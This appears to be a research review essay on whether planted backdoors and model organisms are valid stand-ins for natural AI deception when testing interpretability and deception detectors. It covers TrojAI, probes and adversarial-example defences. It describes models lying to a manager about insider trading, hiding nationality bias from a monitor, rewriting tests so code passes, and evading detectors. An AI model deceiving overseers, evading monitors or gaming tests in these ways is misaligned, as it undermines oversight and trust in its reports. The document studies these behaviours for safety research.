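Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tens of thousands of their natural claims about its behaviour, then tested it with planted hints it had not trained on. One test added the user's opinion to posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong. Before training, the model always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it identified 82% of the cases in which the opinion had made a difference, and wrongly reported a difference in 9% of the others. This may be because varied natural examples are harder to fit with a shortcut.

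### Audits of released models

Developers now use interpretability tools on the models they release, where the findings are harder to check. Karvonen and colleagues describe Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which report each model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic used the tools to look for things absent from the models' output, such as awareness of being tested, reasoning about how they would be graded, or negative emotions. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the readings, because no other evidence could confirm them.

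Success at finding planted quirks would not remove those warnings. The three kinds of tool in the prediction test had found planted quirks but did not help with natural behaviour. Anthropic has also tested its audits on models with planted flaws, including in the games that Redwood Research criticised, but such tests can show only that an audit finds what somebody trained into the model.

A tool may contribute little even when it appears to have explained a natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. For every case, both models named the published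 cause within their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The autoencoder's readings may still have been useful as confirmation, but using them that way requires knowing how often they are right.

For this reason Karvonen and colleagues want tools to succeed first on natural behaviour that anyone can check. They treat their negative result mainly as a sign that tools may also fail on harder cases. This is the screening argument with a different easy case, and the same objection applies. A tool that is good at detecting a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested may still be bad at working out why a parameter name misled the model.

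### Deception that nobody trained in

Deception detectors, including probes, have also been tested without a planted backdoor. In one widely used test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. Smith and colleagues name two groups that used this scenario in 2025 to evaluate detection methods. Any lie comes from the model's ordinary training and the situation in the prompt, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the effects of the method used to plant a backdoor.

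A success would be harder to interpret, because the prompt gives the model a name and an elaborate persona, and the model may treat this as a request to act out a story. Smith and colleagues had the same doubt about MASK, the collection of prompts that includes the secret service agent. They asked several Google models whether its prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use, and the larger and newer models generally answered that most did not. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher, and it almost always dropped its assigned identity when told it could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues concede that asking about realism may itself have raised the suspicion.

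A prompt can also change what the model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Adding the word "pretend" removed the effect. A test that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore penalise a detector for correctly finding no deception.

In a third scenario, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt his plan. A wrong letter alone looks like a deliberate attempt to mislead him, but the response is hard to call deceptive when the model states its aim openly.

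A probe that detects role-played lying might also detect real lying, but we can't tell from a high score on these tests whether it does, because the examples may be mislabelled.

### Why good labels are missing

Calling a statement strategic deception requires knowing what the speaker believes and wants. Smith and colleagues point out that animals' motives are usually easy to guess, so an observer can infer their beliefs from their actions. A chat model's beliefs and motives are both uncertain. Its beliefs shift with the prompt, and in plain conversation it only makes statements, so an observer has no other actions to compare with what it says. Models that use tools and take actions may provide better evidence.

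One workaround is to label a model's behaviour deceptive when its written reasoning contains an explicit intention to deceive. Such a statement is good evidence, but if researchers count only these cases as deceptive, they will label every unstated deception "honest", and a detector that only picks up deceptive language in the reasoning will look excellent.

The same difficulty arises with model organisms. Researchers can train a model on documents that assert a false claim, but the model sometimes doesn't come to believe it, particularly if the claim is implausible, so they still have to test what the model believes. If they then train it to lie about the belief, they lose the easiest way to test for it.

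Behaviour that emerges from rewards is more natural but no easier to label. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. The training rewarded decisions biased by nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applications from some nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding information on purpose, but Smith and colleagues suspect it had acquired a habit of harsh wording. In 2025 they thought it quite possible that models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings, in which case researchers would have had no true examples to collect.

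Even with better labels, a detector may not work, because a probe needs something that recurs inside the model whenever it deceives. Smith and colleagues draw a comparison with a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. An opponent can see the pattern, but the program may find each move by a separate search and have no internal feature for that attack. They expect simple, reflex-like deceptions to have separate mechanisms. If they are right, a probe that finds one planted reflex may not find another, let alone a deception that the model worked out for itself.

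### What keeps planted tests in use

Natural labels are cheap when editing the prompt can establish the correct label. Investigating one behaviour for their evaluation cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Labels are missing when a prompt edit can't establish the answer, as with an unspoken intention to deceive, and people most want a detector for those cases.

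Developers need evidence before they will act on a detector's alarm, especially if that means delaying a release. Smith and colleagues stress that even a detector that works on strategic deception would be of limited use until somebody could show that it works. Planted models are among the few models on which any such demonstration is possible. That is a good reason to keep using them while natural examples are missing, but it doesn't make a planted reflex a better stand-in for deception.

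Smith and colleagues see more immediate promise in the narrower target of detecting harmful behaviours that a model can learn in training, such as rewriting a software test so that its code passes or sounding convincing to the program that grades it. These behaviours probably involve no strategic intent. Researchers can define them by what the model does, so they could test a detector on behaviour that nobody planted without first determining what the model believed.

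## Whether the benchmarks have steered research

The last step of the worry is that rewarding benchmark scores draws effort away from methods that would transfer. Nobody appears to have published a study that measures this for backdoor benchmarks. Such a study could, for example, compare teams that received TrojAI funding with teams that narrowly missed out, and check whether the funded teams later did less work on unplanted behaviour. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from what funders asked for, what researchers chose to test on, and the reasons they give for those choices.

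### What TrojAI paid for

IARPA published its call for TrojAI proposals in May 2019. It paid selected teams to raise their scores on models with planted backdoors, so TrojAI gave them a goal as well as a test of their methods.

It is much less clear that this money came at the expense of methods that would transfer. IARPA's early programme page, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, already describes the threat as an adversary who tampers with training, so without TrojAI, IARPA would more likely have funded other security research than a search for behaviour nobody planted.

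The programme probably influenced other researchers. According to AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the programme's manager said it was affecting related science before it had finished. However, a manager has an interest in saying so, and the programme could have influenced other research without displacing better work.

Mazeika and colleagues hoped the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge would inspire further research, and Huster and colleagues later tested their linear weight classifier on networks from the challenge and from TrojAI. The classifier needs labelled examples of models with planted trojans, so it would be hard to use on behaviour that nobody planted. The contests therefore attracted work on a method that probably wouldn't transfer, although Huster and colleagues might have worked on planted trojans anyway.

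People who build model organisms are usually more interested in unplanted behaviour than IARPA was, but they have had no contest on the scale of TrojAI. IARPA offered the strongest financial incentives, and it never meant TrojAI's trojans to stand in for natural behaviour. This considerably weakens the claim that the benchmarks diverted effort, at least through prizes and contracts. Both groups also have an incentive to publish.

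### What backdoor researchers test on

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Three appeared in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2023. TrojAI began in 2020, so the timing is consistent with benchmarks driving the growth. But AI conferences were growing quickly anyway, and a review that covers only backdoor defences can't show whether other topics lost researchers.

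The review is more informative about how researchers test their defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The two most common attacks date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Few papers discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor, although the share has grown.

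This pattern can arise without a prize. A researcher who wants to show that a new defence beats an older one has good reason to reuse the older one's dataset and attacks, and training on small images takes little compute. These choices may still produce methods suited to those conditions. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with representative defences, and on ImageNet-1K only one, Metasift, disabled the backdoor and kept the model accurate. The others either left the backdoor active or badly reduced the model's accuracy. Most of these defences try to remove backdoors or clean the training data, so the result is only suggestive for tools that identify hidden behaviour. But it shows that defences that succeed on the usual planted-backdoor tests can fail even on larger tests of the same kind.

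Abad and colleagues also come close to saying that the field has misdirected its effort. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, and Abad and colleagues argue that this focus neglects more effective ways to intervene before and during training. ARC's theory pointed to the same conclusion. TrojAI gave its entrants only finished models, so it may have added to the imbalance, but Abad and colleagues don't blame benchmarks for it. A simpler explanation is that anyone who downloads a model from the internet has only the finished model to inspect.

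### Planting because natural examples are scarce

Research on model organisms shows another reason people rely on planted behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) asks whether training a model to be more consistent amplifies or suppresses its bad behaviour. The researchers induced four kinds of misalignment with small datasets, rather than using naturally occurring misalignment, because they wanted clear and controlled failures. For one kind, they trained a model only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, then checked whether it would also confirm wrong answers. The paper isn't about detection, so nobody could have chosen these models to improve a detector's score.

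Smith and colleagues started with a similar hope, that fine-tuned organisms would let them avoid some of the difficulties with labelling. They became more cautious, though not because of any leaderboard, and they still call the technique promising.

The most direct evidence that benchmarks have steered research would be decisions to keep or drop methods because of their scores on planted models, and a few such decisions are on record. While developing AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues dropped steering directions based on personas after a quick test, and Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their main results. But these were choices about which tools to run in a single study. There seems to be no documented case of a laboratory ending or continuing a whole research programme because of a score on planted models. The reply that screening saves years of work has the same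 problem, because nobody has documented those savings either.

### Casper's case for trojans

Stephen Casper, the first author of the two studies in which people used interpretability tools to find trojans in image classifiers, accepts much of the worry but still defends the tests. He argues that, for an engineer debugging a deceptive model that already exists, the model's flaw is like a trojan because both appear only on inputs that are hard to find during development. He also expects both to involve substantial machinery inside the network, which a good tool should be able to find.

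Casper also lists ways trojans differ from deception. Researchers usually plant a trojan by inserting a trigger into the training data, which is not how deception would arise. When other researchers relabelled pictures that already contained the trigger object, several detectors failed. A trojaned model also misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears, while a deceptive system might change its behaviour gradually. Casper added this difference after a reader pointed it out. The same reader objected that a classifier trained on many clean and trojaned models would do much worse on problems that arose within a model. Casper agreed that crude poisoning may be easy to detect with shortcuts that are useless for subtler flaws.

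The method Casper recommends for fixing such flaws does not rely on traces left by planting them. A deceptive system might, for example, wait to misbehave until it sees the factors of an enormous number, which nobody could produce during training. Casper suggests altering the system's internal activations until it acts as though it had seen the factors, then training it to behave well in that state. He is only one researcher, but his example is evidence against the idea that everyone who works with trojans ends up looking for artifacts.

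Participants in an online discussion of a 2022 survey of alignment research disagreed about the incentives. One feared that academics trying to win a trojan competition would therefore pursue strategies that work on present models but fail on much more capable ones. This is almost exactly the third step of the worry, although the participant also thought the competition might be very helpful. Someone replied, largely accepting that the risk existed but saying that organisers and grant-makers were responsible for preventing it. If a contest rewards the right things, people who care only about winning can still produce useful work.

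Another comment in that discussion expressed doubt that trojans were a good model of deception at the time, because brute-force optimisation found the triggers too easily. The commenter recommended longer and more complicated triggers in systems that make a series of decisions, but still valued the existing research as groundwork because they believed research should be judged by where it takes the field.

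The complaint about easy triggers no longer fits language models well, since the gradient searches in ToxScreen never recovered a planted trigger. The principle that benchmarks lay groundwork for later research is harder to assess. TrojAI did move on to game-playing agents and large language models, but the trojans were still planted. Judging a benchmark by its eventual consequences can also excuse almost any benchmark for a few years. No one has yet shown that a detector from these contests finds natural trojans, though one might reasonably expect that by now.

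Some people would put more effort into models with planted backdoors. A commenter on *psa almost nobody is working on alignment* suggests that developing model organisms might be the best way to work on alignment, and finds it plausible that most of the task is better measurement and scientific understanding. If so, time spent on model organisms is hardly a diversion. But this argument assumes that what researchers measure in them matters outside the laboratory, which is disputed.

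### A precedent from adversarial examples

Something similar has already happened in another area of machine-learning security, research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly, such as a picture of a cat with changes too small to notice that a classifier labels as a dog. The usual attack uses the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever increases the error, and repeats.

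*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is about defences that stop this attack by making the gradient useless rather than by making the model less fragile. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before classification. Values of 123 and 123.1 both become 120. Because the tiny change makes no difference, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But a value of 126 becomes 130, so slightly altered pictures that fool the classifier may well still exist. The defence will look excellent against the standard attack but offer little protection.

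An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it. They compute the gradient as if rounding left each pixel unchanged, then test the altered picture with the rounding switched on. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other ways to spoil a gradient. One is to make random changes to the network or the input, which an attacker can counter by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The other is to feed the output of one computation into the next many times, so that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker can get around that by searching only among inputs that the defence would leave unchanged.

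The 2018 paper used techniques like these to defeat seven of the nine peer-reviewed defences it examined from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference.

The field then began to expect researchers to try adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and by 2020 this had become the usual standard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though the developers had all attempted adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own careful attempt to break it. A developer who wants a defence to succeed has little reason to put that much effort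 into breaking it.

The experience with adversarial examples makes the worry about backdoor benchmarks more believable. Good researchers can spend years on methods that work only against a fixed test, and a better rule about testing may change what they report more than what they build. The closest equivalent test for backdoor detectors is an attacker who knows the detector and tries to evade it. Abad and colleagues count about 58% of backdoor defences as considering such an attacker, but the experience with adversarial examples suggests that some of those attempts were half-hearted. A backdoor can also evade a detector without being designed to. Yan and colleagues beat several detectors just by training the backdoored models more heavily than usual.

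However, the comparison with adversarial examples fails in an important respect. An adversarial example made by a researcher is an instance of the actual threat, because anyone can check that the altered picture fools the classifier, and a criminal's picture would fool it in the same way. A planted backdoor is also an instance of the threat if the threat is a saboteur. If the threat is behaviour that arose in ordinary training, a planted backdoor is only a substitute for it, even if the backdoor was designed to evade a detector. Natural behaviour isn't tuned against the detector unless developers train a model to satisfy it, so a detector that an adaptive planter can beat might still find natural behaviour perfectly well. Surviving every adaptive planter would not show that a detector works on natural behaviour either.

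The episode also provides little evidence of lost opportunities. A good deal of work was wasted on the seven broken defences, but nobody knows what their developers would have done with a better test from the start.

### Criticism from the people who build the tests

Since 2024, the sharpest criticism of planted tests has come mostly from people who build or use them. Anthropic warned that the strong signal in its sleeper agents might be an artifact, and Minder and colleagues showed how much a model can reveal about its narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which used sparse autoencoders to study how training on narrow data can produce much broader misbehaviour, acknowledges similar limits in its own audit. It calls the audit relatively straightforward because the researchers could compare the model before and after brief training. The data was so narrow,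 and the misbehaviour so prominent, that one would expect the misbehaviour to be among the most noticeable changes inside the model. The paper adds that auditing a model after longer and broader training might require other tools.

Wang and colleagues checked what eleven earlier projects with model organisms had measured. All eleven reported how often the model showed its planted behaviour. Four fully reported whether the model had kept its general knowledge, and only one fully reported whether its activations looked natural. None fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation, though four did so in part. Builders had mostly checked that the planting worked, understandably, since an organism without the behaviour is useless. As a result, for several years few of them looked for the damage and traces that later turned out to matter.

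The newer projects do look for them and vary their recipes, as AuditBench and the Model Organism Lottery both do. This is some evidence against the worry, because researchers who only wanted high scores would have little reason to publish how fragile those scores are.

Still, most of this work has produced more planted models. Szablewski and colleagues made well over a hundred to show how much the recipe matters, and Wang and colleagues added dozens more. In their standard for realism, Wang and colleagues openly assume that a realistic organism should generally resemble the model it came from in its answers and activations. This is a sensible way to remove the accidental effects of bad training. But if natural deception did leave a visible mark on unrelated text, as Cloud and Slocum think scheming might, an organism with that mark would be rated less realistic because of a realistic trait.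 Even better planted models can't settle this without some natural cases for comparison.

Some of this effort was useful. Researchers needed the extra organisms to learn that one recipe wasn't enough, and a laboratory can now avoid trusting a tool just because it worked on a single organism. The more convincing sign of correction is that some of the same researchers have started testing on behaviour that nobody planted, as Karvonen and colleagues did with tools they had helped to develop.

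A few self-critical groups may not be typical, and criticism can circulate for a long time before ordinary practice changes. The common attacks in Abad and colleagues' review were years old when the later papers used them, and defences against adversarial examples kept failing after researchers knew how to test them properly. A future review could check whether practice has changed by counting how many new detection papers include at least one behaviour that nobody planted. A rise in that number would be better evidence of a change in direction than another set of model organisms, even a carefully made one.
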